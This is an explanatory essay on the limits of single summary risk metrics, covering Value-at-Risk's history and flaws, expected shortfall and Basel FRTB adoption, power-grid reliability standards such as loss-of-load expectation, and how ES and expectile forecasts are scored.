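# Single summary metrics in risk management and what they miss in complex systems

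## What a summary risk metric is and why institutions use one

A summary risk metric is one number that represents the risk of a whole system, portfolio or model. Banks report Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. Factories report injury rates, and AI developers report benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. The people who read these numbers, such as board members and regulators, usually don't work directly with what is being measured, and the number is often most of what they know about it.

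How much a single number can convey about risk depends on what risk is, and risk analysts have had trouble agreeing on that. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years of work.

### Three questions and a curve

A definition that engineers still teach comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split risk into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? An analyst answers with a list in which each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the entire list:

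R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

They also added a line for "other" scenarios, meaning those nobody has thought of. The analyst estimates their probability from the fact that none has happened yet.

To turn the list into a curve, an analyst sorts the lines from least to most damage and adds each line's probability to those of every line with greater damage. Each sum is the chance of damage at least that large. Plotted against damage, the sums form a staircase that descends to the right, and a smooth line through it is the risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick held that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey risk. They thought one curve was not enough either, because the analyst is unsure of the frequencies and needs a family of curves to show how unsure. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, though she allows that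 the word can simply mean the probability of failure in a given period.

Two systems with very different patterns of loss can have the same expected loss, which is the sum of each damage times its probability. If one system loses 10 every year and another loses 1,000 in one year of a hundred and nothing in the rest, both have an expected loss of 10 a year. On the graph, expected loss is the area under the risk curve. That area is a rectangle 1 high and 10 wide for the first system and 0.01 high and 1,000 wide for the second, so the areas are equal although the shapes differ.

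An owner who sets aside 10 a year can cover the steady system's losses indefinitely. For the rare-loss system, she would need a hundred years to save enough to cover one loss of 1,000, and the chance of at least one such loss in that time is about 63 percent.

Many different risks therefore have the same expected loss, so the risk can't be identified from that value alone. A blind spot of a metric is a difference in risk that leaves the metric unchanged or moves it the wrong way. A different statistic will separate these two systems, but which one looks safer depends on the statistic. The median annual loss is 10 in the steady system and zero in the rare-loss system, so the rare-loss system looks safer by the median, although the steady system looks safer by the worst year. Kaplan and Garrick drew risk curves for two designs and noted that the risks clearly differ but neither is plainly bigger.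 An analyst can force a ranking by assigning a utility to every level of damage and averaging, but they said this loses a great deal of information. They wondered whether it would be better to show the decision-maker both designs and ask if the safer one is worth its extra price.

Averaging is the last of several reductions. Kaplan's example is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01 percent, which would cost $100,000, injure two people, cause environmental problems and embarrass the company. To put these consequences on one axis, someone has to price the injuries and the embarrassment. The resulting curve omits the names of the scenarios, so an engineer cannot tell from it which pipe to fix. Merging the family of curves into one then discards the analyst's uncertainty about the frequencies.

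### Four kinds of number

People call many different figures "the risk". Four kinds are worth distinguishing, mostly because each has to be checked in a different way.

A statistic of the loss distribution summarises the possible losses together with their probabilities. Expected loss is such a statistic, in euros per year where the consequences have a price, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, sets out. VaR is another. Given the distribution, a statistic has a correct value, and a long enough record of losses can show that an estimate of it was wrong. (For the rare-loss system, "long enough" means centuries.)

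A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to count. One example is the notional value of a bank's derivatives, which is the face amount used to calculate what the parties owe each other. In an interest-rate swap, two parties might exchange interest on $100 million without ever exchanging the $100 million itself. If the bank signs a second swap that exactly reverses the first, its notional value doubles but its exposure to interest rates falls to zero. Testing a proxy requires comparing it with the harm it stands for, which often cannot be counted.

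A composite score is a weighted combination of several measures. A hospital might count each infection as equal to two falls and publish the total. Records of past losses cannot settle whether two is the right weight, because the weight partly reflects how much worse someone considers an infection than a fall. A useful check is to vary the weights within a reasonable range and see whether the ranking of hospitals changes.

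A limit is a decision about the highest value a number may take, not a measurement. For instance, managers may decide that a trading desk can carry a VaR of at most $5 million. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, only in combination with its benefits and the drawbacks of the alternatives, so setting any limit also requires a judgement about benefits. A desk that stays within its limit has complied with its managers' decision but may still be unsafe.

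The same figure can serve several of these purposes at once, which causes much of the confusion. Jorion, a finance economist, described how VaR went from a passive measure to a tool for setting risk limits and capital charges. Once an institution uses a statistic to decide how much someone may trade, that person has a reason to want it lower.

### What makes a system complex

Expected loss works well in some settings. An insurer that covers 10,000 owners of the rare-loss system, whose losses are independent, needs to know little else. Its expected bill is 100,000 a year, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, is about 10,000. In roughly two years out of three, the bill is therefore within ten percent of the mean.

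Now suppose all 10,000 systems contain the same part, and a flaw in that part causes all the losses. The insurer's expected bill is still 100,000 a year, but it pays nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and 10 million in the remaining one.

Shared causes are one of four features that make a system complex for the purpose of measuring risk. Another is interaction, where the danger from one part depends on the state of the others. A blocked valve, for example, is harmless until the pump behind it starts. The third is feedback, where an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Falling prices force some investors to sell, and their sales push prices down further. The fourth is adaptation, where people change their behavior in response to rules and measurements, so the distribution of future losses depends partly on current risk reports. A large bank has all four features. Casinos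 can rely on averages for roulette because the wheel has none of them.

A summary metric usually depends on the history of a system's parts and an assumption about how those parts combine. Each of the four features can make that assumption wrong while the history still looks fine.

### The 4:15 report

VaR grew out of such a problem. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) describes how trading firms borrowed more and took on more kinds of derivatives through the 1970s and 1980s, while each desk adopted whatever measure suited its own trades. An oil desk might track its delta, the sensitivity of its positions to a small move in the oil price. A currency desk had a delta for the yen, and nobody could add the two. According to *Risk Mismanagement*, a New York Times Magazine article (Nocera, 2009), J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, did not know whether the risk in the bank's stock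 portfolio cancelled the risk in its bonds or added to it.

The system that J.P. Morgan built in the late 1980s worked roughly as follows. Every day the trading units e-mailed in the sensitivities of their positions to several hundred risk factors, and the bank added these up factor by factor. It then calculated the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's value by combining the totals with a table, updated each quarter from historical data, of how much the factors varied and how far they moved together. Assuming the value followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the bank converted the standard deviation into a dollar loss that it expected to exceed on one day in twenty. Holton writes that from 1990 these VaR figures went with the day's profits and losses into a report for the 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting, and then to Weatherstone.

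Citibank separately developed a similar metric. Brown (2026), in *Wrong Numbers and Risk Managers*, recounts that in 1991 John Reed, who ran the bank, saw that the notional value of its foreign-exchange derivatives exceeded its capital. Reed threatened to close the derivatives business unless someone produced a risk metric he could tolerate. His staff developed capital-at-risk, which, like VaR, summarized "the risk" in a single number. But capital-at-risk measured risk over a year at a confidence level of 99.97 percent, whereas VaR measured it over one to ten days at 90 or 95 percent.

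Accounts differ on whether VaR or Weatherstone's daily report came first. Brown, an early developer of VaR writing thirty-five years later, says that Weatherstone demanded a single page on his desk fifteen minutes after the New York close, and that the invention of VaR then made the page possible. Holton and Nocera say VaR came first. Both drew on Till Guldimann, who ran the VaR team, so their accounts are not fully independent, but Guldimann was closer to the work and their order seems likelier. A crude form of VaR, under another name, was already in use in 1980. According to Holton, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was by then setting capital requirements to cover, with 95 percent confidence, the losses a firm might suffer in the thirty days it would take to wind it up.

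J.P. Morgan made its method public in October 1994, publishing a fifty-page technical document and a free data set for roughly twenty markets (*Return to RiskMetrics*, 2001). Four years later, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against market losses.

### The case for one number

One benefit of VaR was that it let banks compare traders. Before VaR, when a trader who had reached his limit asked for more capital, Guldimann could only ask around whether he was "a good guy" and knew what he was doing. With VaR, he could compare the trader's profits with his VaR, and the result with other traders', which left less room for favouritism.

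VaR also simplified limits. J.P. Morgan replaced a cumbersome set of limits on notional amounts with limits on VaR, which traders could use for bonds or currencies as they chose. Holton cites a 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers in which 30 percent already used VaR to support their limits.

A limit of this kind also lets a manager delegate. Brown wrote in *An Unexpected Twist*, a chapter of his book *Red-Blooded Risk*, that the heads of Citibank, Bankers Trust and J.P. Morgan wanted a handle on trading businesses they did not understand. A chairman cannot review every position in a large bank, but he can read one page. Weatherstone could read his while the index futures and currency markets were still open and there was time to act, whereas a full risk analysis could come months too late.

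A specific number makes forecasters accountable because it can turn out wrong in public, a benefit that critics of single numbers most often overlook. Brown recalls that traders made the early promoters of VaR bet cash on it at 19 to 1, the odds implied by a loss that should exceed the figure one day in twenty, while executives demanded charts comparing predicted and actual losses each day. Neither test could have been applied to a paragraph warning of "elevated risk". Goldman Sachs made similar comparisons daily. Its own finance chief told Nocera that after the mortgage business lost money ten days running in December 2006, about fifteen people met for three hours to go over a report of every position the firm held, and that the firm cut its mortgage risk before the crisis. In his account, the numbers prompted the meeting, and people made the decision by examining the positions and arguing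 about the market.

Nassim Taleb, the former options trader and best-known critic of VaR, told Nocera that it was a fraud because knowing what happens 99 percent of the time reveals nothing about the other 1 percent. Brown answered that the 99 percent matters too, and that a firm that neglects it will not have a business. Richard Bookstaber, a hedge-fund risk manager, complained about VaR for half an hour over dinner but conceded that he would use it if forced to state his firm's risk. Brown and Bookstaber work with risk models for a living, so their support for VaR deserves somewhat less weight. Still, VaR is better than the alternatives at most banks, which were notional value and asking around.

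Ranking traders requires a single number, or at least a rule that produces a single order. But a bank can set limits on three quantities as easily as on one, check all three against experience, and fit them on the same page by 4:15.

### How one number can mislead

The rare-loss system shows the simplest danger, which is that a metric can stay low for decades because the loss that matters has not happened yet, or because that loss lies in the tail, the range of rare and very large losses that many metrics exclude.

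The number itself also contains error. Holton describes an experiment in which Marshall and Siegel (1997) asked eleven software vendors, all of which had implemented J.P. Morgan's method, to calculate the one-day VaR of the same portfolios from the same data. The answers for foreign-exchange forwards were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the median answer. For interest-rate swaps, it was 21 percent. The vendors disagreed even though they used the same data, formula and definition, and a chairman who receives one figure from one vendor would never learn of the disagreement.

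A shared cause, such as the insurer's flawed part, can turn thousands of small independent losses into one enormous loss without changing the expected loss. Different kinds of harm, like those in Kaplan's fire, can't be totaled until someone decides how many dollars equal an injury, and two honest analysts may decide differently. A proxy can also stop tracking the risk it stands for. For example, a plant's injury rate may fall because fewer people slip on the stairs, while the chance of an explosion rises.

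People also change their behavior in response to the metric. Guldimann, who had done as much as anyone to spread VaR, told Nocera that banks began to pay managers for making profits with a low VaR. The managers responded by taking large positions in trades that made small, regular gains and very rarely lost, but lost hugely when they did, because these trades kept their reported VaR low.

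## Losses beyond a threshold: Value-at-Risk and power-grid reliability

Such trades have a low VaR even when it is calculated correctly, so the managers in Guldimann's account did not have to falsify anything. VaR marks the point where the worst losses begin and does not depend on how large those losses are.

### What the definition leaves out

Let L be the loss over some period, with gains counting as negative losses, and let α be a confidence level such as 95 percent. Then

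VaR_α(L) = the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

A bank with 1,000 days of results can estimate its 95 percent daily VaR by sorting them from best to worst and taking the 950th. The fifty worse days affect the estimate only through their number, so it would be the same if the loss on the worst day had been ten times as large.

The rare-loss system has one bad year in a hundred, so its 95 percent annual VaR is zero. If the loss in that year grows from 1,000 to 1 million, the VaR is still zero, although the expected loss rises from 10 to 10,000 a year. Raising the confidence level only moves the threshold. At 99.5 percent, the original system has a VaR of 1,000, but adding a disaster with a yearly chance of one in 300 would still not change it. Citibank's capital-at-risk, at 99.97 percent, covered all but one year in about 3,300, and no bank has records long enough to check such an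 estimate.

VaR can also fall when risk rises. Suppose a trader sells a contract that earns her $1,000 on most days but loses her $1 million on one day in 200, on average. She loses about $4,000 a day on average. But because the bad day has a probability of only 0.5 percent, her 99 percent VaR is minus $1,000, which is a gain. If she sells ten of these contracts, all of which go wrong on the same day, her VaR falls to minus $10,000, even though she could now lose $10 million in a day instead of $1 million.

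### Two loans

VaR sometimes penalizes diversification, which many people expect a risk measure to reward at the very least. Suppose a bank makes a loan of 100 that has a 4 percent chance of default, and it would lose the full amount in a default. The bank has a 96 percent chance of losing nothing, so the loan's 95 percent VaR is 0.

If the bank makes a second loan of the same kind to an unrelated borrower, the chance that neither borrower defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 percent. This is below 95 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 100, the loss from one default, even though each loan alone has a VaR of 0. If the bank instead lent all 200 to one borrower, its VaR would be 0, but its chance of losing the entire 200 would be 4 percent, compared with 0.16 percent with two borrowers.

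Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure should have. The one that VaR lacks is subadditivity, which means that the measured risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of its parts' measured risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

The other three properties are easier to satisfy, and VaR satisfies them. Doubling a position should double its risk, a position that never does worse than another should not have a higher risk, and adding cash should lower the risk by exactly the amount added. "Coherent Measures of Risk" calls a measure with all four properties coherent.

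They wanted subadditivity for practical reasons. Without it, a firm could cut its capital requirement by splitting into subsidiaries, and a customer of an exchange could post less collateral by opening two accounts. Managers also couldn't control total risk by limiting each part. If two lending desks each have a VaR limit of zero and each makes one of the loans above, both comply, but the bank has a VaR of 100 even though the limits add up to zero.

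How much this matters depends on the portfolio. VaR is subadditive at the usual confidence levels if the positions jointly follow a normal distribution. It is also subadditive for many fat-tailed assets if the threshold lies far enough out in the tail and the average loss is finite. Violations come mainly from positions whose chance of a large loss is slightly below the tail probability used to set the threshold, such as loans to sound borrowers or insurance sold against a market crash. These positions closely resemble the trades that Guldimann's managers chose.

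Some theorists reject the axiom that a merger cannot increase total risk. If a healthy company merges with a shaky one, the shaky one's debts can bankrupt both, whereas separate incorporation would have protected the healthy one. This objection is fair for companies, but it does not justify VaR's result in the example, because one bank already holds both loans.

Expected shortfall (ES) does have the property. It is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, and it also goes by the name conditional VaR, or CVaR. Formally, it averages VaR over every confidence level beyond α:

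ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

For a single loan, the worst 5 percent of cases consist of the 4 percent in which the bank loses 100 and 1 percent in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the worst 5 percent consist of the 0.16 percent in which both borrowers default and 4.84 percent in which only one does, so the average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5, or 103.2.

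| Position | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

The pair has a higher ES than one loan of 100, but a lower ES than the sum for two such loans (160) and a lower ES than lending the same total to a single borrower. VaR reverses the ranking of the last two rows.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure is equivalent to a scenario method. An analyst picks a set of alternative probability distributions, calculates the expected loss under each, and keeps the largest. For 95 percent ES, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than twenty times as likely as it was originally. The most pessimistic distribution for the two loans raises the chance of a double default from 0.16 to 3.2 percent and gives the remaining 96.8 percent to a single default. The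 expected loss is then 6.4 + 96.8, which is again 103.2. ES is therefore the highest expected loss the bank could face if it had underestimated the probability of its worst outcomes by a factor of up to twenty.

### Jorion and Taleb

The best-known argument about VaR took place before most of this theory was published. Taleb attacked VaR in a magazine interview around the start of 1997, Jorion defended it, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997). By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points, but he wanted to suspend VaR as "potentially dangerous malpractice", while Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods.

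Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, pointed out that a VaR estimate varies with the sample used to compute it, so VaR carries a risk of its own. He still called the measure indispensable for controlling risk, and held that even a rough estimate of the size of a bet would have helped in the derivatives disasters of the time. In one of these, the treasurer of Orange County, California, borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates and lost about $1.6 billion in 1994.

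In his answer on Orange County, Taleb rightly pointed out that leverage can be calculated by simple division. If a fund has borrowed up to ten times its capital, a 10 percent fall wipes it out. But this is a weaker argument against VaR than he thought, because a simpler measure could have revealed the problem without VaR failing to do so. VaR also covers options and currencies, for which a leverage ratio can be close to meaningless.

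His statistical objection, that the error in the estimate can exceed the quantity being estimated, is wrong when the distribution of daily results doesn't change. If a bank's results follow a bell curve and the bank reads its 99 percent VaR directly from 250 ranked days, the standard error is about 10 percent of the VaR. If the bank calculates VaR from the standard deviation instead, the error is about 4.5 percent. With a much fatter tail (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the error from ranked days rises only to about 23 percent.

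Taleb's main objection to VaR was that the world is not stable. Bonds rallied sharply during the stock market crash of 1987, so traders came to count on them as protection, and those who did, including Taleb, lost money in the smaller crash of 1989. Because people adjust to the last disaster, the next one looks different. Taleb also wrote that he had often seen moves of seven standard deviations or more in quiet markets. Under a bell curve, a daily loss of that size should occur about once in three billion years. Such moves are strong evidence against the bell curve but weaker evidence against VaR, because VaR's definition does not assume a bell curve and a bank can calculate it with another distribution.

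He also argued that the purpose of risk management is survival, an objection that would hold however good the data were. He cited a Chicago legend about a trader who made 8 million in eight years and lost 80 million in eight minutes. The trader managed risk well most of the time, and for those eight years his VaR would have looked acceptable and been accurate.

### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

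The financial crisis tested both men's claims. A loss larger than the day's VaR is called an exception, and a correct 99 percent daily VaR should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. UBS disclosed 29 for 2007, and Deutsche Bank disclosed 12 for 2007 and 35 for 2008. If the models had been right and the days independent, the chance of ten or more exceptions in a year would have been below three in ten thousand.

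The models failed by Jorion's own standard, as estimates of where the worst 1 percent begins. To VaR's credit, the failures were public, and supervisors already required banks with more exceptions to hold more capital. But the rule was slow because it counted exceptions over a year, and the banks needed the capital sooner.

An exception count has the same blind spot as VaR itself. A day that overshoots by one dollar adds one to the count, and so does a day that bankrupts the firm. UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007, as it told shareholders the following spring, and much of the money went on positions that had barely registered in its VaR. The bank held the safest slices of mortgage pools, which absorb losses only after every other slice is gone. On many of them it bought protection against the first few percent of losses and treated the rest as fully hedged, because history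 suggested that losses would never go further. They did, and UBS had no protection beyond that point. (An ES from the same model would have been almost as low.)

Jorion's case for VaR is still useful, but in a narrower form than he claimed. VaR gives a trading desk a boundary for ordinary losses, and experience can show that the boundary is in the wrong place. Regulators had also used VaR since 1998 to decide how much capital a bank needs to survive extraordinary losses, and it was a poor basis for that decision. A rule that ties limits to VaR can also force banks to sell into a falling market.

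### From VaR to expected shortfall

In 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital, proposed dropping VaR. It adopted the new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. Under the standard, a bank that uses its own models to calculate capital for market losses must use 97.5 percent ES instead of 99 percent VaR.

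Lowering the level from 99 to 97.5 percent keeps the two measures comparable. If losses follow a bell curve, 99 percent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the average and 97.5 percent ES is 2.34, so a bank with such losses would need about the same capital as before. A bank with fat-tailed losses would need more. For the t distribution mentioned above, ES is about 11 percent higher than VaR. For the trader who earns $1,000 a day and occasionally loses $1 million, the 99 percent VaR was a gain, whereas the 97.5 percent ES of one contract is a loss of $199,200. The Committee kept VaR for checking models against daily results because ES is harder to check that way.

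Ten years after the Committee adopted the framework, the largest trading centres still do not apply it in full. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives the history. Members of the Committee first agreed to start in January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan went ahead, but the EU postponed its start twice, to January 2027, because the United States had not committed to a date and European banks might have had to hold more capital than their American competitors.

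The Commission then had no postponements left, so its act of 4 June 2026 lets the rules begin on 1 January 2027 but adds three years of relief, to the end of 2029. A bank whose capital requirement would rise can offset the increase with a multiplier, recalculated every three months. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* called this a three-year delay, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or EU governments. Legally, the rules still start in 2027, but for banks that would have needed more capital, the effect is close to that of a delay. Permanent changes were still under discussion in December. According to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, dealers wanted a new correlation parameter that would give them credit for diversification across asset classes.

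In Britain, most of the new Basel rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but the part on internal models, which includes ES, follows on 1 January 2028. Until then, banks may keep using their existing models. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) reported that the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, was still consulting on that part in June.

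On 19 March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on ES, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). The proposal has no start date, which makes it hard for risk teams to get money for the work, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. The regulators do not appear to have issued a final rule by the autumn.

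Even where the framework is in force, few banks calculate capital from ES. Many instead choose a standardized approach, in which the regulator prescribes a weight for each kind of exposure. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS both did so. The European Commission wrote of "a very limited adoption worldwide" of internal models.

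The entry conditions explain much of this. Each trading desk must show that the profits and losses from its risk model match those from its own pricing, and desks have failed this test for reasons that may have nothing to do with a bad model. Banks must also show enough real prices for each risk factor over the preceding year, and a factor with too few prices carries a separate, often heavy charge. These data requirements are so demanding that most banks avoid calculating the measure that replaced VaR, which does depend on the tail. The Commission's relief turns the desk test into a monitoring tool, lowers the number of prices a bank needs, and lets banks run the calculation weekly instead of daily. According to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026), the relief has so far done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

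### One day in ten years

Power planners have used a measure with the same fault for longer than banks have. Loss-of-load expectation is the average number of days a year on which a grid cannot meet demand. A planner simulates thousands of years of weather, demand and plant breakdowns, counts the days with a shortage in each year, and takes the average. The customary American standard is 0.1 days a year, or "one day in ten years". (Some planners read the phrase as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which can be a much weaker requirement, since most shortages last only a few hours.)

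Neither Value-at-Risk (VaR) nor loss-of-load expectation measures how large a loss is once it passes the threshold. VaR gives the loss that would be exceeded with a chosen probability, while loss-of-load expectation gives how often a power shortfall of any size is expected.

Imagine one grid that runs short by 100 MW for one hour, once in ten years, and another that runs short by 10,000 MW for a full 24-hour day, also once in ten years. Both have a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1 days a year and both meet the standard. Expected unserved energy separates them. It is the average amount of electricity that customers want and do not get:

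EUE = the expected sum, over all hours of the year, of max(0, demand − supply)

Over a decade, the first grid fails to deliver 100 MWh, or 10 MWh a year, and the second fails to deliver 240,000 MWh, or 24,000 MWh a year.

Texas came close to the second case in February 2021. Extreme cold raised heating demand while shutting down power plants and cutting the gas supply to many of them. The joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that the grid operator had ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, the largest controlled blackout in American history. The cuts lasted about 70 hours, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. The state health department later counted 246 deaths from the storm.

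Measured by loss-of-load expectation, the Texas blackout counts as three days, the same as three evenings on which the grid runs short by 100 MW for an hour. Those three evenings would leave 300 MWh undelivered, while the shortfall in Texas was on the order of a million MWh. The harm also grew faster than the number of megawatts cut. In a small shortage, utilities rotate the outages so that each neighbourhood loses power for perhaps an hour. In Texas, the cuts were so deep that many utilities had no circuits left to rotate after sparing those that served hospitals and other critical users, and the same homes stayed cold for days.

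Unserved energy does reflect the depth of shortfalls, and Australia has long based its reliability standard on it, with a ceiling of 0.002 percent of annual demand. But it is an average, so it can hide the difference between frequent small shortfalls and rare large ones. A grid that falls short by 1,000 MW for one full day every year has an expected unserved energy of 24,000 MWh a year. A grid that collapses once a decade can have the same average, though its customers would experience something quite different.

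Planners have therefore begun to set several limits at once. In August 2024 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a standard that limits the frequency, duration and depth of shortages. They should occur no more than once in ten years on average, last less than 12 hours, and stay small enough for utilities to rotate the outages safely. The standard includes a small tolerance for exceeding the limits on duration and depth. The outages during the 2021 storm would have exceeded both of those limits.

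In 2023, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana, combined a limit on how often shortages occur with limits on how long, how deep and how large in total they can be in all but the worst 2.5 percent of simulated years. It calls the last three limits value-at-risk (VaR), a term from finance. They are a clear improvement on counting days with shortages, but they share a gap with VaR in finance, because a shortage that occurs less often than one year in forty can be any size without exceeding them.

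## Why replacing one number with a better one is not enough

Expected shortfall (ES) corrects the two main faults of Value-at-Risk (VaR), but it is harder to check against results and usually harder to estimate. The other possible replacements also have drawbacks.

A risk manager would want at least four things from a measure, and some of them conflict. It should rise when the losses in the tail get larger. It should be subadditive, so that limits on the parts also limit the whole. One odd entry in the data shouldn't change it much. Finally, she should be able to compare forecasts of it with outcomes in a way that scores good forecasters above bad ones.

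### Scoring a forecaster

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. The rule has to suit the number forecasters are asked to supply. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how misleading a mismatch can be. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset with an average value of 1 and had three forecasters predict it. A statistician knew the process and forecast the true expected value each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05.

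The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error. When Gneiting divided each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist came first.

Squared error is the right rule for the mean because the expected penalty for a forecast x splits into two parts:

E[(x − L)²] = Var(L) + (x − E[L])²

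The forecaster cannot affect the first part, and the second is zero only if she reports the mean. For VaR, the right scoring rule is the pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. At the 95 percent level, the penalty is 0.95 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar therefore reduces the penalty by 0.95 on days when the loss is above the forecast and adds 0.05 on other days. The two effects balance when the loss exceeds the forecast on 5 percent of days, which happens when the forecast equals the 95 percent VaR.

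Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives the true value, and only the true value, the lowest expected penalty. Gneiting showed that ES is not elicitable, and the loans from the previous section help explain why. A loan of 100 with a 4 percent chance of default has a 95 percent ES of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. If such a scoring rule existed for ES, a forecast of 80 would have the lowest expected penalty in both cases.

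If a coin toss decides which of the two positions the bank holds, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties for the two positions, so 80 must still be the best forecast. But the ES is now 88, because the worst 5 percent of cases include 2 percent in which the bank loses 100 and 3 percent in which it loses 80. No penalty rule can therefore make the ES the best forecast both for each position and for the coin toss between them.

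If two vendors sell expected shortfall forecasts, a bank has no scoring rule that reliably picks the better one from those forecasts alone. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reports that some people took this as a reason to keep value at risk.

Fissler and Ziegel found a way around the problem. They proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. The link between the two measures makes this plausible:

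ES_α = VaR_α + E[max(0, L − VaR_α)] / (1 − α)

For the single loan, VaR is 0 and the expected loss beyond it is 4, so ES is 4 / 0.05, or 80. Once a forecaster has stated her VaR, the rest of ES is an ordinary average, which a scoring rule can evaluate. The thesis *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out a drawback, which is that a bank can then compare ES forecasts only if each is paired with a VaR forecast. The bank therefore still has to collect VaR, even though ES was meant to replace it.

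### Checking expected shortfall by other means

Supervisors mostly test whether one bank's forecasts fit its own results, which is a different task from ranking rival methods. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2013) reports Acerbi and Székely's argument that elicitability matters only for ranking. Acerbi and Székely designed simulation-based tests of ES.

Emmer and her co-authors propose a simpler check, which treats ES as roughly the average of four VaRs. For 99 percent ES, these are the VaRs at 99, 99.25, 99.5 and 99.75 percent. Over 1,000 days, the bank should see about 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 losses beyond these thresholds. The check doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the last threshold, so someone still has to inspect the largest losses by hand. The Basel Committee suggested a version with two thresholds, at 97.5 and 99 percent.

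Some reinsurers instead test the whole forecast distribution. For each outcome, they record where it fell in that distribution, as a percentile. If the forecasts are accurate, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 and show no pattern over time.

The lack of a scoring rule is therefore a weaker objection to ES than it first appeared. The theory also assumes more regularity than a bank's results have, because each day's result comes from a somewhat different distribution. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* finds it unclear how the theory applies in that case. But the practical checks test several thresholds or an entire distribution instead of the single reported figure, and Emmer and colleagues concede that ES needs more data than VaR for the same certainty.

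### Expectiles

Another family of measures, the expectiles, is both coherent and elicitable. The mean is the level at which the expected overshoot above it equals the expected undershoot below it. An expectile, e, gives the two sides different weights:

τ × E[max(0, L − e)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(0, e − L)]

This gives the mean when τ is 0.5. When τ is 0.96, overshoots weigh 24 times as much as undershoots, and the loan of 100 has an expectile of 50. Two such loans to unrelated borrowers have an expectile of about 68, while a single loan of 200 has one of 100, so expectiles reward diversification as ES does. They also have a scoring rule, squared error with the same unequal weights. According to Emmer and colleagues, Ziegel proved that no other measure that depends only on the loss distribution is both coherent and elicitable.

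Expectiles, however, miss some concentrated risks. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a manufacturer with a 4 percent chance of default and another 100 to its supplier. The supplier defaults whenever the manufacturer does, and also in another 6 percent of cases, so the second loan can never cushion a default on the first. The 95 percent ES reflects this, at 80 and 100 for the loans separately and 180 for the two together. The expectiles are 50 and about 73 separately but only 103 together, a 16 percent discount for diversification that does not exist.

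Expectiles are also hard to explain. A board member can picture the average of the worst 5 percent of years more easily than a balance of weighted overshoots. Emmer and colleagues concluded that expected shortfall (ES) was the best of these measures for practical use. One of those colleagues, Tasche, had helped to define ES, but the mathematical problem with expectiles doesn't depend on his judgement.

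### One bad day

A bank that estimates 99 percent ES from 500 trading days averages the five worst daily losses. If those were $3 million, $3.5 million, $4 million, $4.5 million and $5 million, its ES is $4 million. If the worst loss had been $25 million instead of $5 million, its ES would be $8 million. The 99 percent VaR, which here is the sixth-worst loss, would be the same in both cases.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo studied this difference in 2010 by measuring how much an estimate changes when an analyst adds one observation. They found, according to Emmer and colleagues, that ES calculated from past losses changed much more than VaR and that, unlike with VaR, the change depended on the size of the new observation. They also identified a general conflict between subadditivity and this kind of robustness.

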